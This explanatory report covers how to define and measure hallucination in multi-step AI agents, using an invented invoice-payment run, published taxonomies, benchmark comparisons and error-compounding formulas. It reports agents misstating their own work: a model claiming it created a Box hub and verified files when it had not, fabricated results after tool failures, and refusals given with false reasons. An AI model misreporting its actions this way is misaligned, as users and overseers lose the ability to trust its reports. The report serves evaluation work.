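# How to evaluate hallucination risk in multi-step AI agents without a standard benchmark

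## What counts as a hallucination in an agent's run

Large language models sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that have no basis, which researchers call hallucinations. In a chat, a reader may catch one before it does any harm. But developers now also use these models as agents, which can take actions such as searching databases, sending emails, editing files and moving money. An agent that hallucinates can act on the false statement, then base further actions on the first. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes the move from chatbots to agents as a shift from single answers to actions taken over many turns.

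No accepted test measures how often an agent hallucinates. Several research groups have published their own tests since 2025, but they disagree about what to count, so an evaluator has to start by defining hallucination.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its task, reasons about what to do next and writes a tool call, which is a request to outside software that names a tool and its arguments. The software returns a result, called the observation, which the model reads on its next turn. Each turn of reasoning, action and observation is a step. The program around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions and tools, runs the calls and determines when the run ends. The full step-by-step record of a run is the trace (many papers say "trajectory").

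In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, for example, a model running a small shop told customers for a time to send their payments to an account it had hallucinated. Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model could search the web, send email, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and set the checkout prices. It found suppliers, ordered products when stock ran low and emailed people at Andon Labs to ask them to fill the shelves.

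*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), formalizes the loop. The agent never sees the true state of the world. It holds a belief state b, which is its current picture of the situation, and a goal g. From these it forms a plan, p = Φ(b, g), and turns the plan into an action, a = E(b, p). The world changes, the agent receives a partial view of the change, and it updates its memory and then its belief. Because every plan and action depends on b, a false entry in b can affect every later plan.

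### An invoice run

In this invented run, a company asks an agent to pay an invoice from a supplier, Norfield Paper, and the agent takes eight steps.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the invoice | Norfield Paper, invoice 2291, $2,360 |
| 2 | Find the purchase order | Same supplier, same amount, goods delivered |
| 3 | Look up Norfield's bank details | Status "ok", account number field empty |
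| 4 | Search the ledger for an earlier payment | None found |
| 5 | Set up Norfield as a payee, account 40718826 | Accepted (the tool checks only the number's format) |
| 6 | Pay $2,360 to that payee | Payment confirmed, with a reference |
| 7 | Mark invoice 2291 as paid | Entry saved |
| 8 | Report to the user that Norfield has received its money at account 40718826 | Run ends |

The harness prompts the agent for a one-line note on each observation. After the lookup in step 3, the agent writes: "Norfield's account number is 40718826." No tool returned that number, the user never gave it, and the account belongs to a stranger. Every later step is correct given the number, and none produces an error message.

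The lookup in the example was an unsignalled failure because the tool reported success but returned no usable data. The agent's note is a fabrication, a hallucination in which the agent invents a value or source, or reports an action it never carried out. Propagation is the spread of an error to later steps, as happens here when steps 5 to 8 rely on the number. If the agent had noticed the problem at step 5 and asked the user for the details, that would have been recovery. Step 3 is the root step, the earliest step where a correction would have made the final result right.

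Step numbers depend on the harness. Without the notes, the invented number would first appear in the agent's reasoning at step 4 or in the arguments at step 5, though the mistake would be the same. Evaluators should agree on a convention before they compare where hallucinations first appear across agents.

### Wrong actions and hallucinated actions

Agents make many mistakes that are not hallucinations. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test built from frozen moments in agents' runs, distinguishes hallucinations from other mistakes by their cause. It defines a wrong action as any action that is incorrect or suboptimal and so leads to a bad outcome. A hallucinated action is a wrong action based on information that the agent made up or misperceived in its context. Other wrong actions have causes such as unfamiliar software, poor planning, or a history too long for the model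 to handle.

One of their cases contains both a wrong action and a hallucinated one. An agent had to message two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, separately about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open Mark's conversation, but it put an extra argument in the click command and the window stayed on Mike. Zhang and colleagues attribute that error to limited knowledge of how web pages work, so it was only a wrong action. The agent then assumed that the switch had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike. That second action was hallucinated because the agent's observation still showed Mike's conversation.

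The distinction also works well when the source is false. Suppose the supplier database had returned the full number of an account that Norfield closed last year, and the agent had copied it exactly. The payment would not reach Norfield, so the action would be wrong, but the agent would have made nothing up, and the fault would lie with whoever maintains the database.

A lucky guess is harder to classify. Suppose 40718826 happens to be Norfield's real account. The agent still had no basis for it, and the trace is identical to the original run's. But the supplier gets its money, so the action is no longer wrong in the sense of leading to a bad outcome. Hallucinated actions are therefore not a subset of wrong ones, though most will be wrong. It is safer to ask separately whether an action turned out badly and whether the agent had grounds for it.

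Some actions are hard to classify as hallucinated or not. Zhang and colleagues add a class of "incomplete" actions for when an agent keeps looking for a missing button without inventing one or reporting that it is missing.

### Evidence or truth

Each of the rival definitions covers one of those two questions. Both grew out of older work on text generation, in which researchers distinguished text that is unfaithful to its input from text that is false about the world.

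Under the evidence-based definition, a hallucination is a claim or action that the agent presents as grounded but that its instructions, history and observations do not support. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in industrial maintenance, gives a formal version. Let g be the reasoning or action at step t, E the observations from all earlier steps, K the task specification, and R the role assigned to the agent. Then g is a hallucination if it is inconsistent with E, K or R. Consistency requires that E, K or R contain or imply every entity, value and claim in g.

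We can apply this to the invoice run without knowing Norfield's real account number. The number 40718826 is a hallucination because it appears in no instruction or observation, and nothing in them implies it. "History" here must mean only the agent's actions and their results, not its own notes. If notes counted as evidence, an invented number would become supported as soon as the agent wrote it down.

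The truth-based definition compares the final answer with the correct one. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 693 annotated traces, counts a run as hallucinated when its result y differs from the known right answer y*. It defines the responsible step as the earliest one where correcting the step and continuing the run from there would have led to y*.

On the original invoice run the two definitions agree. They part on the variations:

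- In the lucky guess, y = y*, so the truth-based definition finds no hallucination. The evidence-based one finds the same fabrication as before.
- With the outdated bank record, y ≠ y*, so the truth-based definition finds a hallucination. The evidence-based one finds none.

An agent may also stop at step 3 and tell the user that the bank details are missing. A company would want this, but the formula alone would count it as a hallucination because the result differs from a paid invoice. Liu and colleagues avoid this by removing runs that end without a task-completing answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) handle it better in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They also grade answers against the truth, but they put honest failures in a separate category.

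Their work includes a real case in which the definitions can disagree. An agent had to total a company's revenue, but a faulty file read returned only half of the rows. The agent added up those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues label this a fabrication. Under the evidence-based definition, the label depends on what else the agent had seen. If an earlier observation gave the number of rows, or the output was visibly cut off, then the claim "across all rows" was unsupported. If nothing revealed the fault, the agent summed its evidence correctly and the error came from the tool.

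The best argument for the truth-based definition is that people and models can apply it consistently. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models grade the same 216 runs. The models agreed on 67% of runs (κ = 0.58) when sorting them by type of behaviour, such as retry loop, drift or fabrication, and on 94% (κ = 0.91) when comparing final answers with the truth. κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

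That gap overstates the case somewhat, since choosing among many behaviours is harder than answering one question about evidence. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used an evidence-based scheme in which the judge, a language model that scores another model's output, saw the query, the tool's result and a description of what the tool could do. The judge matched human labels with a κ of 0.89, though on a sample of only 30 items with one tool each. Agreement was lower on the longer traces of Badave and colleagues, where κ between the automated judge and the human reviewers was 0.456 across 225 industrial runs. So the evidence-based definition does reduce reliability, and the reduction probably grows with the length of the run.

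The evidence-based definition is still the better choice for estimating risk, and the rest of this report uses it. In live use, the correct answers aren't available to check against. The company learns Norfield's real account number only when Norfield complains. The truth-based count also depends on luck as well as the agent's behavior. Suppose the bank field is empty in 200 runs. The agent fills in a number in 30 of them, and in 12 of those 30 it copies the number from a similar record and happens to be right. The evidence-based rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the truth-based rate is 18/200, or 9%. If next month's suppliers have fewer similar records, the truth-based rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

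The evidence-based definition misses the payment based on the outdated bank record, so an evaluator needs both an end-to-end test and a step-level audit. An end-to-end test scores a whole task by its final result, so it would catch that payment but miss the lucky guess. Only a step-level audit finds the lucky guess, because it checks each claim and action in the trace against the evidence the agent had at that point.

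A third definition is best avoided. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) defines a hallucinated action as one that does not reduce the expected time left to complete the task. Patching a vulnerability that does not exist would count, which is reasonable, but so would shutting down an unrelated component through bad judgement or rereading an invoice to check the amount. This definition may suit a planner that has to choose between candidate actions, but it does not let an evaluator distinguish hallucinated actions from those that are merely wrong.

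### What "presents as grounded" covers

Sethi and colleagues give a useful set of borderline cases. A user asks for an account balance and the tool returns status "ok" with the unreadable value "#Zx!!". An agent that answers "$4,182.30" has plainly fabricated. An agent that answers "The current balance is #Zx!!" has invented nothing, but it has passed off garbage as a balance, and Sethi and colleagues count that as fabrication too. It is certainly a hallucination, since a corrupted field does not support any claim about the balance. (Under the narrower sense of fabrication given above, it is not a fabrication.)

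An agent may also refuse a request and give a false reason. For instance, it may say it has no access to account balances just after calling a tool for fetching them. Sethi and colleagues call this an unfaithful refusal and exclude it from their fabrication rate. It is also a hallucination, because the stated reason contradicts the agent's own instructions. Evaluators easily miss these refusals because they look like caution.

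A hedged answer gives a value and warns that it may be wrong. In a chat, this should not count as a hallucination, because the guess is not presented as grounded. In an agent's run, it depends on what the agent does next. An agent that writes "account number assumed, please confirm" and waits for a reply has not hallucinated. But if it sends the payment without waiting, it has treated the guess as fact, and the guess counts as a hallucination.

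### Where hallucinations arise

Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage of the loop where they occur: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and, in multi-agent systems, communication. Liu and colleagues use five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and human interaction) with 14 sub-categories. Six places in a trace are worth checking. The invoice examples are variations on the run above, and the labels are the nearest fit in each scheme.

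| Where it arises | Example | Lin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans to pay a second invoice that the user never mentioned | Reasoning | Planning |
| Retrieval | Searches for "Norfield Packaging", a name found nowhere in the task | Memorization, if it searches its own memory | Retrieval |
| Reasoning | Concludes that an order for $2,630 matches an invoice for $2,360 | Reasoning | Reasoning |
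| Tool use | Calls an account-checking tool that the harness does not offer | Execution | Tool use |
| Reading results | Takes an empty field for an account number | Perception | Retrieval (misstated context) |
| Final report | Says it emailed Norfield a receipt, with no such email in the trace | Execution | No separate category |

The final report deserves its own row because it is often the only part a user reads. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a test of agents on office software, includes a trace in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub" in the file-storage service Box and add some research files to it. The model tried a different feature and got a result with every field null. It then listed the existing collections and found only "Favorites". Its last message stated that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result, but it had done none of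 these things.

Zhang and colleagues classify hallucinations by which part of its context the agent contradicted, rather than by stage. They distinguish unfaithfulness to the task instructions (paying the second invoice), to the interaction history (paying the same invoice twice) and to the current observations (the invented account number). This scheme is more practical for scoring because the scorer knows what to compare the action with. Classifying by stage is more useful to a developer who has to fix the agent.

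### Where the taxonomies disagree

The largest dispute is over false inputs. Liu and colleagues count incorrect user messages as one kind of hallucination and factually incorrect retrieved text as another. Those two kinds make up 91 of their 443 hallucinated runs, about a fifth. Judging by their descriptions, many of the agents in those runs may only have believed what they read. Lin and colleagues go further by including faulty sensors, such as a camera with a distorted lens. Even Badave and colleagues, whose general definition is based on evidence, describe their "factual" type as a claim that ground-truth data contradict.

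Researchers also disagree about whether errors of logic are hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues classify flawed logic and planning as wrong actions rather than hallucinations, and Pysklo and colleagues treat reasoning failures and bad parameters as separate from hallucination. Liu and colleagues do count mistakes in mathematics, and *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, counts broken logic as well as seeing buttons that are not there. A workable rule is to count an error only if the agent asserted something its evidence does not support. A wrong total presented as the sum of the invoices counts because the invoices do not support it. Working in an awkward order is only inefficient, since it asserts nothing.

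By the same rule, most omissions are not hallucinations. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that search the web and write reports, includes a "noise-induced" type of hallucination, in which the agent retrieves relevant evidence and then neglects it. Overlooking a document is a real weakness, but the agent has not yet claimed anything, and it hallucinates when it writes that no such document exists.

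One mistake can also get several labels. The invented account number is a misreading at step 3 and a made-up argument at step 5. Badave and colleagues found more than one type in 48.7% of their hallucinated runs. Liu and colleagues' ten annotators at first agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, but agreed on the category only 81.9% of the time. Scorers should therefore be free to give several labels, and they should not add up the totals per type to count hallucinations.

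Inherited errors change the count most. Liu and colleagues trace a chain of errors back to its start, so the invoice run has one hallucination, at step 3. Zhan and colleagues treat propagation as a separate type and measure it as the share of actions built on earlier hallucinated content. By that measure, steps 5, 6 and 7 also count, which is three of the run's seven tool calls, in addition to the original fabrication. Both figures are useful, but they should be reported separately, as one original hallucination and the number of later steps that relied on it. Adding them together would make an agent look worse merely because its task went on for longer after the same mistake.

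## Which public tests exist and why none is a standard

Public tests relevant to agent hallucination fall into three groups. Some check a model's answers in a single reply or a conversation. Others score agents on whether they complete a task. A small, recent group checks for hallucinations in agents' runs. This last group is closest to what an evaluator needs, but its tests count different things and none has become a standard.

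### Tests of answers and conversations

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests what models know from their training. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, assembled 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. It published 600 of them and kept the rest private. A model may answer or admit that it doesn't know, and its hallucination rate is:

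incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among all questions.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high effort) have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is about 57% because those 12 are a share of the 21 in every 100 that it does not get right. On the older version, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, compared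 with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A low hallucination rate does not always mean few wrong answers. A weak model that gets 10 questions in 100 right and hallucinates on 20% of the other 90 would give 18 wrong answers. That is 50% more than Fable 5.2 gives, though the weak model's rate is only about a third as high. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%.

The rate is evidence only of a model's tendency to guess instead of admitting ignorance. The agent in the invoice run faced a similar choice at step 3, when a tool returned a result with an empty field. AA-Omniscience includes no tool results or later steps, so it cannot show whether a model that declines an obscure question would also stop at an empty field.

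*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations instead. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. A judge then looks up the sources, reads their full text and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. In programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it tries to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

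Fan and colleagues ran two of the models both with and without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates in percent.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
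| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search lowered both averages a lot, but the rate rose for Opus 4.5 in programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Both increases are small enough to be chance. Each programming figure comes from 600 responses, so the 3.3-point increase has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The 2.1-point legal increase has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, since each figure comes from at most 1,500 claims and claims from the same reply tend to be wrong together. The results show that search sometimes fails to help, but they are weak evidence that it raises the rate.

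Search was better at preventing invented sources than invented content. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims unsupported by their source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because the models could not open PDF papers from the links they found. Agents can fail similarly by calling the right tool and then misreporting what it returned.

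In a side experiment with 350 short questions, models were more likely to admit ignorance about artworks and papers that did not exist than about real but obscure ones. A test that uses only fictitious names may therefore overstate how careful a model is.

HalluHard is closer to agent work than AA-Omniscience because a model can repeat its mistakes later in a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies reappeared in later ones. But the tested models only write replies and don't take actions such as paying an invoice or editing a file, so the test leaves out hallucinated actions and their consequences.

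### Tests of task success

Most agent benchmarks measure whether the agent finishes the job. In EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, for example, agents carry out business workflows with live tools, and Artificial Analysis grades them on the final state of the databases.

A score that counts only correctly completed tasks treats an invented answer and an honest report of failure alike. Suppose two agents each pay 70 out of 100 invoices correctly. For the remaining 30, the first tells the user that the bank details are missing, while the second makes up account numbers and sends money to strangers. Both agents score 70%.

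Kaynar and colleagues made agents' tools fail and found that the agents still reached the correct result in 19–68% of runs, but confidently fabricated a result in 6–26%. A success score would show only the first range. Tools that returned partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs, whereas outright refusals such as "permission denied" mostly led to honest failure.

Success scores also miss hallucinations in runs that succeed, such as the lucky guess of Norfield's account number or a false claim to have emailed a receipt.

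Some newer tests do penalize hallucination. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 private legal tasks. Graders check each document the agent produces against the task's sources and give no credit to one with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This removes the reward for bluffing, but an incomplete document can also lose credit, so readers cannot tell from the overall score how often the agent hallucinated.

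Most benchmarks do not score individual steps at all. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, surveyed 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026 and sorted them by how finely they score:

| Level of scoring | Benchmarks | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end of the run | 30 | 68% | SWE-bench, GAIA, τ²-bench |
| At several milestones | 10 | 23% | TheAgentCompany, PaperBench |
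| At every turn | 4 | 9% | Mind2Web, API-Bank |

Oh and colleagues call their survey non-exhaustive, and they limited it to tests of problem-solving, so it is weak evidence of how many hallucination tests exist. It does show that ordinary agent benchmarks rarely provide step-level results. Even the four benchmarks that score every turn may check only whether each action was correct, not whether the agent had grounds for it.

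### Tests of agent hallucination

The direct tests measure either how often agents hallucinate or how well a judge finds hallucinations in existing traces. In the first group, *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) removes something that an in-car assistant needs and checks whether the assistant admits the gap. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) covers the misuse of tools and their results, and *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers legal agents. In the second group, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HaluCheck, a test built by planting errors in text and in agents' traces.

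| Test | Date | Contents | What it counts | Scoring | Whose performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | July 2025 | Frozen moments from agents' runs | Actions that contradict the instructions, history or observations | Model as judge | Agent's |
| AgentHallu (Liu and colleagues) | January 2026 | 693 traces from 7 agent frameworks | Hallucinated runs and the step responsible | Comparison with human labels | Judge's |
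| DeepHalluBench (Zhan and colleagues) | January 2026 | 100 research queries | Unsupported claims, neglected evidence, departures from the request, propagation | Automated pipeline, four separate scores | Agent's |
| CAR-bench (Kirmayr and colleagues) | July 2026 | 240 tasks, 90 of them on hallucination | Failure to admit a missing tool, parameter or result | Simulated user, plus code and model checks on policies | Agent's |
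| ToolFailBench (Soni) | July 2026 | 1,000 single-turn tasks | Skipped tools, ignored results, fabricated output, needless calls | Majority vote of a rule-based program and two judges | Agent's |
| LexAgentHallu (Zhou and colleagues) | September 2026 | 3,414 legal questions | 27 types of legal and process error | Model as judge, with checklists | Agent's |
| HaluCheck (Qiu and colleagues) | November 2026 | 42,980 pairs of clean and altered samples, about 15,000 of them from agents | Planted errors found, and the earliest faulty step | Comparison with the known errors | Judge's |

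Zhou and colleagues also cite ToolBeHonest, an older test from 2024 that covers tool-using agents in general domains.

In tests of judges, the share of samples that contain a hallucination depends on how the test was built, but it is easily misread as an agent's hallucination rate. About 64% of AgentHallu's traces contain a hallucination, which reflects the runs Liu and colleagues collected. HaluCheck pairs each altered sample with a clean one, so its share is half.

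The agents' own rates also depend on how the researchers chose the tasks. Zhan and colleagues ran two research agents on a larger pool of queries, kept the 75 that produced the most hallucination, and added 25 queries that have no answer. For their closed-ended questions, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six models all failed on each of four attempts. Selecting hard cases makes weaknesses easier to find and agents easier to tell apart, but the resulting rates will probably be much higher than in ordinary work.

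### Why none has become a standard

Researchers share some agent benchmarks. Oh and colleagues note that Google used τ²-bench, a customer-service test scored on task success, to evaluate its frontier models. Tests that measure hallucination directly are less widely shared. Qiu and colleagues compare HaluCheck with eight other benchmarks, of which only AgentHallu covers agents. Kirmayr and colleagues compare CAR-bench with three tool-use benchmarks, none of which is in the table above. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, includes AA-Omniscience and the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model leaderboard in its section on factuality, but neither follows an agent through a task.

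No test has become a standard partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination, especially whether errors of logic do. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors such as "1+1=3" and failures to retrieve the right document. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats invalid reasoning as one of two main kinds of hallucination.

Even with one definition, the choice of unit can make the result many times larger or smaller. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices and makes 20 claims in each run. In 25 runs, the bank lookup returns an empty field. In 15 of those runs, the agent invents an account number and states it twice. It makes no other mistakes.

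| What the rate covers | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 30 of 2,000 | 1.5% |
| All runs | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Tasks with a hallucination in at least one of three attempts | 25% × (1 − 0.4³) | 23% |
| Runs with missing data | 15 of 25 | 60% |

The third row assumes each invoice with an empty field carries the same 60% risk on every attempt. All four figures are correct, and each uses a unit similar to one in published tests. HalluHard counts claims in three of its subjects, and LexAgentHallu's main measure counts runs. CAR-bench reports how many tasks an agent passes on all three attempts, and its hallucination tasks include only cases where something is missing. DeepHalluBench uses several units, and Zhan and colleagues warn against adding its scores together.

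Results also depend on the agent framework. Zhou and colleagues ran the same models with the same legal tools in several frameworks, and recorded how many runs contained at least one process error, such as misreading a tool's output. In LawThinker, the figure was 46% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Plan-and-Execute, the figures were 67% and 64%, which narrowly reversed the models' order. No fixed correction can convert scores from one framework to another if the ranking of models changes.

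The figures that AI companies publish have a similar problem. OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed the figure after launch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the model), scaffold (another word for harness) and run. That variation is about as large as a 4% rate itself. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for the same model on AA-Omniscience, so a "hallucination rate" means little without the name of the test.

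Agents' runs are also hard to repeat. Zhang and colleagues note that hallucinations occur unpredictably and that an agent in an interactive environment sees different material each time. If the invoice agent stops at step 3 on its second attempt, steps 5 to 8 of the first attempt can't be compared with anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore freeze a run at a chosen moment and test only the next action. This makes the test repeatable, but it cannot show how the agent would have reached that moment or whether it would have recovered afterwards.

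Human labeling is slow and expensive, so tests either stay small or rely on automated judges. To check their scoring, Zhan and colleagues had two people label 20 research traces, which contained about 8,800 claims, actions and parts of queries. Fan and colleagues report that their annotators needed about 10 hours for some 120 claims about academic papers. At that pace, 8,800 items would take over 700 hours, though many steps in a trace are quicker to check than a claim about a paper. Oh and colleagues say a person may need a couple of hours to understand how a task is set up. Qiu and colleagues planted their errors partly because natural hallucinations are infrequent and expensive to label.

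Any established test will soon become outdated. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, an older factual test in which about 3% of the questions are faulty, so there was little left to measure. Their own published results stop at models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer releases have replaced. Developers may also train on public questions, so *ToolFailBench* recommends held-out or refreshed tasks for leaderboards. But replacing questions makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, most models scored lower, although the models had not changed.

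### Choosing a test to borrow

An evaluator can still save a lot of work by borrowing tasks, fault types or scoring rules. A public test is worth borrowing if it meets most of these conditions:

- It measures agents' own behaviour, unless the evaluator needs it to choose a judge.
- Its rules fit the evidence-based definition. A quick check is to apply them to the variations on the invoice run: the lucky guess should count, but the outdated bank record and the honest report of missing details should not.
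- It runs in the harness that the company will actually use, and it saves full traces so that the evaluator can rescore them.
- It includes tasks that the agent can complete. Otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score. CAR-bench has 100 ordinary tasks for comparison, and 250 of ToolFailBench's tasks are controls.
- Some of its items are private or easy to replace. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience v1.1, average scores differed by only 0.2 points, which suggests that models had not memorized the public questions. An evaluator can make the same check by writing new versions of some borrowed tasks.
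- It allows several attempts at each task. On CAR-bench's tasks with ambiguous requests, GPT-5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 68% of tasks but succeeded every time on only 36%.

A public test gives the strongest evidence when used to compare two models, or two versions of one agent, on the same tasks in the same harness. It can also reveal kinds of failure to look for in the company's own traces.

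It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent will hallucinate in use. Suppose the invoice agent's model fabricates on 18 of CAR-bench's 90 hallucination tasks, or 20%, and one in 50 of the company's bank lookups returns an empty field. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of fabrications on 0.4% of invoices. With only 90 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% runs from about 13% to 29%, so the estimate ranges from 0.26% to 0.6%. That range holds only if the agent treats a missing account number the way it treats a missing function in a car, which only a test on the company's own invoices can check.

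## How errors build up over a chain of steps

The invoice run has eight steps and one original hallucination. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make something up, so a test on short tasks can make the agent look safer than it will be in use. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the risk of a whole run from the error rate of a single step. A simple formula does this, but each of its assumptions can fail.

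### The basic formula

Let h be the probability that the agent hallucinates at any one step. Suppose that h is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects a hallucination. It then gets through one step cleanly with probability 1 − h, through two steps with probability (1 − h)², and through n steps with probability:

P(clean run) = (1 − h)^n

When h = 2%, 67% of 20-step runs are clean (free of hallucination), but only 36% of 50-step runs are. A clean run can still fail for another reason, such as an outdated bank record.

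The formula also gives the longest run that meets a target success rate s. Setting (1 − h)^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − h)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for errors of any kind. The table gives the largest number of steps for which the chance of an error-free run still meets the target.

| Error rate per step (h) | 50% clean | 90% clean | 99% clean |
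|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 steps | 5 steps | 0 steps |
| 1% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 0.1% | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |

Halving a small per-step hallucination rate, h, roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can take with the same chance of avoiding hallucinations. But for 99% of 50-step runs to have no hallucinations, h must be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000 steps.

### Adding recovery

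Agents sometimes catch their own mistakes. Let r be the probability that the agent corrects a given hallucination in time. Each step then leaves an uncorrected hallucination with probability h(1 − r), so:

P(no uncorrected hallucination) = (1 − h(1 − r))^n

If an agent hallucinates at 2% of steps (h = 2%) and corrects half of those hallucinations (r = 0.5), the chance that a run contains no uncorrected hallucination is 82% at 20 steps and 61% at 50, assuming steps are independent. Halving the hallucination rate without any correction would give the same results.

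It matters when the agent notices an error, because some actions are hard to undo. In the invoice run, the agent invents the account number at step 3 and sends the money at step 6. If it notices the error at step 7, it can warn the user, but the stranger already has the $2,360.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for timing by treating a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% last that long.

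We can use these illustrative values to check the simpler formula. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering and a 5% chance of failing at each step, it eventually recovers 25/30, or 83%, of the time. Putting h = 3% and r = 0.83 into the simpler formula gives about 60% at 100 steps, close to the three-state result. The simpler formula is good enough when agents either recover quickly or not at all.

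There is less evidence on how often agents recover. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems and found that 26% of the failures began with a fabrication. In 68 of the runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents often replanned or retried, but no response fully removed the original error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief, then got stuck in the same way again.

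This study explains how recovery fails, but it can't provide a value for r because its sample included no runs that recovered and succeeded. A language model did all the labelling, and Wang and colleagues have no figures for its agreement with human annotators.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports two sets of runs, including both successful and failed episodes, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When the first error came early, agents completed the task only about 3% of the time in one set and 6% in the other. This suggests that early errors are rarely harmless, though difficult chores may cause both early errors and failure.

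### When one error leads to another

The formulas treat steps as independent, but a language model reads its own earlier output at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in that output make new ones more likely.

One experiment used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without reasoning first.

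Part of the decline could come from the growing length of the conversation. To separate this from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, though the largest models had almost no decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

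The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the pattern in earlier turns, or that the models may attend less to those turns because their past reasoning is no longer in the context. Removing earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

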